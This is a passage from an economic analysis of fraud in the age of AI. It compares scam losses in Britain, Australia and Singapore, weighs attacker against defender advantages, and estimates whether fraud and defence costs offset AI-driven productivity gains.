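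Advance-fee fraud grew fastest among the scams for which Business Quarter gives a growth rate. Cases more than doubled in the first half of 2026 and losses rose by 73% to £34 million, so the average loss per case fell by at least 13%. Herley's model predicts this pattern if LLMs make conversations with targets cheaper, because smaller thefts then become worthwhile. Open Banking found a similar pattern in payments made through connected apps, where fraud in early 2026 was more frequent but took less each time.

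Other scams fit this explanation less well. Purchase scams made up 69% of APP cases, and selling goods that don't exist takes little conversation with or without AI. In 2025, losses to investment scams rose by 40% and cases by 26%, so the average loss went up. The average loss from scams that began through phone networks also rose, from about £3,800 in 2025 to about £4,700 in the first half of 2026. Voice clones could have contributed, but so could better records of where scams begin.

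Victims as a group were not much worse off, because banks refunded 65% of APP losses in the first half of 2026, up from 61% in 2025. That left victims with about £110 million of losses, half of what they bore in all of 2025.

### Australia and Singapore

Other countries have had different results, although gangs that target them can use the same AI tools.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Latest change from a year earlier |
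|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, APP fraud | £484m | £576m | Up 22%, first half of 2026 |
| Australia, scams | A$2.03bn | A$2.18bn | Down 17%, first quarter of 2026, one reporting service |
| Singapore, scams | S$1.11bn | S$913m | Down 18%, first half of 2026 |

Australian scam losses rose by 7.8% in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). They were about a fifth higher than in 2021. The ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, emphasises in *Continued action critical to combat fraud* that losses were still 29.7% below the 2022 peak of A$3.1 billion, but 2022 was an exceptionally bad year.

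The 2025 increase is hard to interpret. Combined losses to the five costliest named scam types fell by 9%, and losses to investment scams fell by 11%. Losses in the "other" category rose by half to A$872 million, more than accounting for the overall increase. Some of the data comes from a bank-run exchange that stopped disclosing its contributors in 2025, so the centre can't tell how much new contributors added to the total and finds it harder to remove duplicate reports.

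A national survey avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on victims to report a scam. The Australian Bureau of Statistics estimated that 596,600 people experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. A drop in phishing accounted for more than half of that fall. The survey counts people rather than money, so losses could still have risen.

Australia's blocking of scam texts shows that a defence can succeed without reducing losses. Phone companies reported blocking 153.5 million scam texts in 2025. Reports of text scams to Scamwatch, the centre's reporting service, fell from 77,365 to 29,058, accounting for almost all of that year's fall in Scamwatch reports. Yet losses reported to Scamwatch rose by 5%. Losses to scams that began online rose by 21%, so some scammers may have switched from texts to websites and social media. Many of the blocked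 texts would also have earned scammers nothing, since few people who receive a scam text lose money.

Losses reported to Scamwatch then fell by 17% in the first quarter of 2026. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026) says that reports to police also declined and that bank data, though incomplete, appears to show a similar decline. The centre warns against drawing conclusions from one quarter.

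Australia's new scam law can't explain the fall since 2022, because more than a year after Parliament passed it, the government had still not designated the industries it would apply to. Consumer Action's *Wrong direction* complained that the law was "gathering dust" while losses rose. Voluntary measures by banks, call blocking and the creation of the National Anti-Scam Centre in 2023 are more likely explanations, though the yearly totals don't show how much each contributed.

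Singapore has the clearest decline in scams. Losses fell by about 18% in 2025, to S$913.1 million, according to Malay Mail (2026), and cases fell by 27.6%, to 37,308. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that cases fell by a further 14.4% and losses by a further 17.9% in the first half of 2026.

Singapore's reported fall in scam losses may shrink when police revise the latest figure. Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026) gives losses of S$410.6 million, down 18% from S$500.2 million a year earlier. But the police originally put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). If they raise the 2026 figure by the same proportion, the fall will be 10%. They raised the figure for the first half of 2024 much more,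 from S$385.6 million to S$522.4 million, after reclassifying cases. A revision that large would turn the latest fall into an 11% rise.

The fall in cases is more certain. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) counted 19,665 scams in the first half of that year, and the police later revised that figure by only 21. Scams and other cybercrimes together peaked at 28,625 cases in the first half of 2024 and fell to 18,391 in the first half of 2026, still about twice as many as in early 2021.

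The measures the police credit include directives to Apple, Google and Meta on impersonation scams and a larger system for finding and disrupting scams. The directives seem to address a weakness, because cases in which scammers posed as government officials rose by 123.6% in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Marketing-Interactive's *eCommerce scams surge in SG* (2026) reports that online shopping scams still rose by 19.3% in the first half of 2026, though losses from them were only S$8.3 million.

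Singapore's losses had further to fall than most countries'. Even in 2025, they were about S$150 per resident, compared with about £8 of APP losses per resident in Britain, although the two countries define scams differently. Gangs may also have moved to easier targets abroad, which would lower Singapore's losses without reducing fraud worldwide. Still, Singapore's losses fell for at least a year while AI tools improved quickly, so losses do not inevitably rise when scammers get better tools.

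### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI

Attackers may have the advantage because they can adopt a new model on the day it appears, need to deceive only a few people among thousands, and can test new stories freely since they lose little when one fails. However, banks see every payment, can share what they know, and control the accounts that stolen money has to pass through, which may favour defenders.

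Companies that sell fraud detection give different accounts of how well defences are working. In the UK Finance announcement of the 2025 figures, Kamlesh Harry of Nasdaq Verafin referred to "the technological advantage fraudsters currently enjoy". Jonathan Frost of BioCatch said that banks were "winning the fight against traditional fraud" but that criminals had turned to manipulating people. Both accounts help sell fraud detection, but Frost's fits the British figures better.

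Banks, like criminals, adopt AI quickly. Nearly all the American institutions in PYMNTS's July survey already used it to detect fraud. Commonwealth Bank of Australia uses thousands of chatbots to engage scammers and collect information about their methods. TPG Telecom, an Australian phone company, has kept scammers talking to similar chatbots for a total of seven months. If an hour of a scammer's time is worth $25, the estimate used earlier for compound workers, those months cost the gangs about $130,000, a tiny amount compared with Australia's scam losses.

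Governments are much slower than attackers or banks. Australia's compulsory register of the names that companies use to send texts was due to start only in July 2026, and the EU's new refund rules are probably still about two years away. Attackers therefore have a bigger lead where a defence needs a new law than where a bank can update its software.

A scammer can get by on a few successes only if each one pays well. Thieves who shop remotely with stolen card details took slightly less money in 2025 than in 2016, although they succeeded more than twice as often. Investment scams made up only 6% of British authorised push payment (APP) cases but 38% of the losses, at about £14,900 a case, so an AI that persuades a few more victims is worth a lot to investment scammers.

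Free testing helps scammers most when banks can't observe it. Each attempt to use a stolen card gives the bank information about the thief's device, the shop and the amount, which helps it block the next attempt. A scammer who tries ten stories on ten people over WhatsApp gives the bank no information until somebody pays. The messaging company may see signs of the scam, such as one account contacting many strangers, but it doesn't bear the loss.

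Access to payment data has also not been enough to stop some kinds of fraud from growing. When a victim and a money mule have accounts at the same bank, the bank can see both sides of the transfer, so it should find the scam easier to detect than one that involves two banks. Yet Which? names same-bank transfers among the payments where APP fraud has grown sharply. The refund rule doesn't cover them, so banks may have put more effort into checking other payments. Criminals may also have chosen these transfers for that reason.

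Data sharing has produced only modest measured savings. Members of UK Finance's intelligence unit shared more than 929,000 records in 2025, and UK Finance says this saved £4.9 million. That is about £5 a record and 0.4% of what criminals stole. The true benefit could be larger, because a shared record may help a bank close a mule account before anyone pays into it. In Australia, a temporary task force on romance scams reached a very small part of the problem. It referred 1,004 suspicious transactions for investigation in a year when banks there reported about 200,000 scams with losses.

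Controlling where the money goes can be a strong defence. Britain's bank-funded police unit for payment crime disrupted 157 serious criminals in 2025 and, by its own estimate, prevented £273 million of theft, four times as much as in 2024. Such a large increase may reflect a few big cases, but arresting the people who handle the money would hurt a gang that uses AI just as much as one that doesn't.

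Criminals can also move money through channels that banks don't control, such as cryptocurrency ATMs, which turn cash into cryptocurrency. Australia had about 20 of these machines in 2019 and more than 2,000 by 2026. AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, estimates that 85% of the heaviest users were scam victims acting on a scammer's instructions or people moving money for criminals. In Tasmania, police found that the top 15 users were all victims, who had lost a total of A$2.5 million.

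AUSTRAC has since limited cash transactions at the machines to A$5,000 and required operators to show scam warnings. The limit protects even victims who ignore the warnings, though a determined scammer can direct them to a cryptocurrency exchange instead.

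## Whether fraud and defence costs offset productivity gains from AI

Even where scam losses are falling, as in Singapore, banks, phone companies and customers pay for the defences that keep losses down. AI also helps people produce more, but fraud may offset part of that gain. The claim to test is that the extra fraud losses and defence costs caused by AI cancel a meaningful part, defined here as at least a tenth, of the extra output it makes possible. Fraud that would have happened without AI doesn't count, nor does the cost of defending against it.

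### What counts as a cost

When the gang takes Helen's £20,000, she becomes poorer and the gang richer by the same amount, which economists call a transfer. The theft seriously harms her but doesn't change gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. If the gang is abroad, British people as a group are poorer, even though Britain produces as much as before.

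Labour is different, because people who run or fight scams could be producing something else. For scammers, this lost output is small compared with what they steal. If the estimated 300,000 people in Southeast Asian scam operations each worked 2,000 hours a year in ordinary jobs at $2.25 an hour, they would produce about $1.4 billion of goods and services. Even at five times that wage, they would produce less than $7 billion. Their scams bring the gangs roughly $38 billion a year. Automation would reduce the lost output, since AI-run scams need less labour, but victims would lose just as much.

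Defence also takes labour and lowers the measured productivity of the firm that pays for it. Suppose a bank has 500 staff, earns $100 million a year and buys $40 million of supplies and services from other firms. It adds $60 million of value, or $120,000 per worker. If it spends another $3 million on an outside fraud detection service, its value added falls to $57 million, or $114,000 per worker. If it hires 25 investigators instead, it still adds $60 million of value but has 525 workers, so value added per worker falls to about $114,300.

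The $3 million stays in GDP because it counts as output of the company that sells the service. The economy loses whatever that company's engineers would otherwise have made, which no statistic measures. Some defence spending raises GDP, because a household's subscription to a call-blocking app counts as consumption, and software that a bank will use for years counts as investment. When a foreign gang buys advertisements from an American platform, the sale can count as an American export, although the advertisements help the gang defraud Americans.

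GDP is therefore a poor guide to whether fraud has cancelled AI's gains, and it is better to add up the costs separately. The official accounts don't show the gains directly either, because they have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*). Using their main model, Highfill and Samuels do find indirect evidence that AI raises productivity.

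### How much output AI has added so far

American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s (Chad Syverson, Economic Innovation Group, 2026), but economists disagree about how much AI has contributed. The acceleration began when investment in AI was still small and Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often. Industries that use AI more have contributed more to the acceleration, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

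Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is more optimistic. He told Fortune (2026) that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025 and that the United States was entering a "harvest phase". *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, considers the data too thin to settle the question. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the acceleration in productivity growth probably has older causes.

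Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, also sees only small and debatable signs of a productivity gain. Furman estimates that data centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom have raised GDP by about 0.6%, but this increase comes from extra spending and doesn't mean workers produce more per hour.

If AI caused a tenth of the acceleration that Syverson describes, it had raised American output by about 0.25% by the end of 2025. The true gain could be larger than the statistics show, because firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work to use AI well, and the accounts treat this as an expense rather than an investment. When a bank reorganises its fraud team around AI, the accounts treat that as an expense too, so the bank's measured productivity falls now, though some of the spending will pay off later.

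### Forecasts of the gain

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It estimates the gain in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by multiplying four numbers: the share of GDP from tasks AI can affect, the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced.

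MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula:

- Acemoglu: 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66% over ten years
- Aghion and Bunel: 60% × 50% × 40% × 57% = 6.8% over ten years

The tenfold difference comes from three inputs combined. In Aghion and Bunel's version, the first is three times as large, the second about twice as large and the third one and a half times as large. The formula has no term for fraud or defence, so both results are gains before those costs.

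Newer forecasts are mostly higher than Acemoglu's. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios, without probabilities, in which American GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. Its publisher is the research institute of Anthropic, an AI company, and so has an interest in large gains.

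Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low. Since 2024, models have become able to complete much longer software tasks, as Carollo and colleagues note, which should raise the number of tasks worth automating and the saving on each. But the forecast is still useful as a test, because fraud and defence costs are most likely to offset AI's productivity gains if those gains are small.

Acemoglu also considered new tasks that make money but harm society, such as manipulating consumers more effectively. According to the critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, he calculated from studies of social media that such tasks might raise GDP by 2% but lower welfare by 0.72%. That loss would cancel his 0.66% gain, though he left new tasks out of that total. The essay objects that he gives no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones. The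 economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar objection in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The calculation does show how an activity can raise GDP and leave people worse off, as scam advertising does. But the critics are right that the 0.72% is not a forecast, and it doesn't measure fraud.

### The comparison for the United States

American GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025. The losses reported to the FBI that year were $20.9 billion, or about 0.07% of GDP, and the increase from 2024 was about 0.014% of GDP. The Consumer Federation of America, which tried to include unreported losses, estimated $148.2 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP.

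Acemoglu's forecast implies that AI adds about $21 billion to output each year. Reported losses rose by $4.3 billion in 2025. If AI caused about half of that rise, it cancelled a tenth of the year's gain. Aghion and Bunel's forecast implies a yearly gain of about $210 billion, and the entire rise in reported losses would cancel only 2% of it. If unreported losses grew at the same rate, the total rise was about $30 billion, which is more than the yearly gain Acemoglu's forecast implies and 14% of the gain Aghion and Bunel's implies.

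Defence has to be added to these losses, but there is no reliable total for the United States. Three rough estimates give a range:

- Banks' technical countermeasures once cost about $1.50 for each dollar lost to online banking fraud. Applied to the losses reported to the FBI, that ratio gives $31 billion.
- The LexisNexis survey of financial firms found $4.47 of other costs for each dollar stolen, which gives $93 billion. Some of this is fines and fees, which are transfers too.
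- Bank of America spends just under 1% of its revenue on cybersecurity. If defence costs the whole economy 1% of GDP, the total is $310 billion. This is probably too high, because most firms attract fewer thieves than a bank does.

Let F be yearly fraud losses, D the yearly defence cost, a the share of both that AI causes, and G the extra output from AI. The claim holds if

a × (F + D) ≥ G/10.

The table shows how large a must be. The low total adds $31 billion of defence costs to reported losses. The middle and high totals add $93 billion and $310 billion to the $148 billion estimate. For the two ten-year forecasts, G is the gain after three years, roughly the time that LLMs have been in wide use.

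| Extra output from AI | A tenth of it | Low total, $52 billion | Middle total, $241 billion | High total, $458 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 0.2% of GDP | $6 billion | 12% | 3% | 1% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 1.6% in 2030 | $50 billion | 95% | 21% | 11% |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2.0% of GDP | $62 billion | Over 100% | 26% | 14% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, 8.3% in 2030 | $257 billion | Over 100% | Over 100% | 56% |

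The two available figures for AI's share are the FBI's 4.3% of reported losses and the 19% that American financial firms estimated. If the share is 19%, the claim holds at every cost level under Acemoglu's forecast, only at the highest under Aghion and Bunel's forecast or the modest scenario, and at none in the substantial scenario. If the share is 4.3%, the claim holds only under Acemoglu's forecast at the middle or highest cost level. AI could have caused a much smaller share, and its share of defence costs could differ from its share of losses.

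The cost of defence matters almost as much. If AI's share is 19% and losses are $148 billion, defence would have to cost about $178 billion a year, nearly twice the middle estimate, to cancel a tenth of the gain that Aghion and Bunel forecast.

These calculations count stolen money as a full cost, which makes sense for American households because much of it goes abroad. If only output matters, stolen money should be excluded, which raises the required share from 3% to 7% for Acemoglu's forecast with the middle estimate of defence costs, and from 26% to 67% for Aghion and Bunel's.

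### The comparison for one bank

JPMorgan Chase says AI saves it $2 billion a year, and by the rough estimate given earlier, it spends about $1.5 billion a year on cybersecurity. If AI caused 13% of that spending, or about $200 million, the added cost would cancel a tenth of the saving, rising to about a seventh if AI caused 19%.

The bank's net gain from AI, which extra security costs could offset, may be much less than $2 billion because it also invested $2 billion in AI. If it spends that much every year, it has no net gain yet, and any extra security cost leaves it worse off. If the investment was a one-off, the saving covers it within a year. Some of the saving may also come from catching fraud more cheaply, in which case AI reduces some defence costs while adding others.

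BCG estimates that replacing old encryption in a hurry would cost the world's banks a one-time extra $13 billion. Spread over five years, that is $2.6 billion a year, slightly more than JPMorgan alone says it saves with AI. The executive who expected upgrades to cost the bank more than AI would save may be right about that bank, particularly if its systems are old, but the industry should be able to afford them.

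### Costs that are hard to count

Fraud also harms people who are never defrauded. The Consumer Federation of America says its earlier estimate for 2024 does not fully capture legal fees and lost productivity. The estimate also omits losses caused by people's wariness of scams. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) reports that about one in five Americans has lost money to an online scam or attack. Many others have learned to ignore calls from unknown numbers, so a plumber can't reach a customer to confirm a visit, and a hospital can't fill a cancelled appointment.

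If the roughly 270 million American adults each spent one minute a day checking suspicious calls and messages, that would take 1.6 billion hours a year. At the average wage, that time is worth $57 billion, or 0.18% of GDP, nearly as much as three years of gains under Acemoglu's forecast. But most of the time would come from leisure, which people may value at less than their wage, and people were already deleting spam before LLMs existed. If AI caused a fifth of the checking and people valued their time at half their wage, the cost would be about $6 billion.

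Delaying a payment usually costs little. A firm that waits one extra day for $10,000 loses about $1.40 in interest at 5% a year. The cost is much higher if the delay makes a house purchase fall through or leaves a small firm unable to pay its staff. In-person checks cost more each time, but firms need them less often. If 100,000 firms each paid for one extra $1,000 trip a year to confirm a large deal face to face, they would spend $100 million a year in total.

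Excluding people from banking may do more harm than these averages suggest. A bank that worries about mule accounts can refuse applicants who look risky, such as recent immigrants with no credit history. In the Project Hertha simulation, a bank that used the setting that found half of the criminals and closed every flagged account would shut out nearly three honest customers for every criminal. Someone without an account may struggle to receive wages or rent a flat, but this harm barely shows up in GDP.

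GDP also excludes victims' distress, which can last for years. The forecasts leave out some benefits of AI too. Korinek and colleagues place no value on its use at home, such as help with a form or a child's homework, because most of that lies outside GDP. Nobody knows which omission is larger. Even if the total benefits exceed the costs, they may not go to the people who bear those costs, such as Helen, who lost her savings.

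### Whether costs or gains will grow faster

The claim that fraud and defence costs offset productivity gains from AI is most plausible for the first years of AI use. Banks and customers are already paying for better defences, while most firms are still learning how to get more output from AI. When the gain is only 0.2% of GDP, a small share of fraud costs cancels a tenth of that gain.

It could also stay true for longer if costs keep rising quickly. If losses and defence costs both grew by 26% a year until 2030, the rate at which reported losses grew in 2025, and GDP grew by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the middle total would rise from 0.8% of GDP to 1.9%. If AI caused all of that increase, the increase would cancel about 70% of the gain in the modest scenario and 14% in the substantial one. With the low total, those shares would be 16% and 3%.

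That would require AI to cause nearly all the growth in fraud, but losses were already growing faster than this before ChatGPT. Fraud also faces limits that don't apply to ordinary work. Scammers compete for mule accounts and victims, whereas a firm that uses AI to write software or process insurance claims doesn't make it harder for other firms to do the same. Defenders can also respond to rising losses, as Singapore's recent figures suggest.

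The costs and gains are also linked, because models good enough to run a convincing scam for weeks could do a great deal of useful office work. In the substantial scenario, AI adds about $2.6 trillion a year at today's prices. A tenth of that is more than the middle estimate of all American fraud and defence costs, including those unrelated to AI. Fraud and defence are therefore more likely to offset a meaningful part of a small gain than of a large one. If AI raises output by several percent, they will probably offset less than a tenth of the gain.
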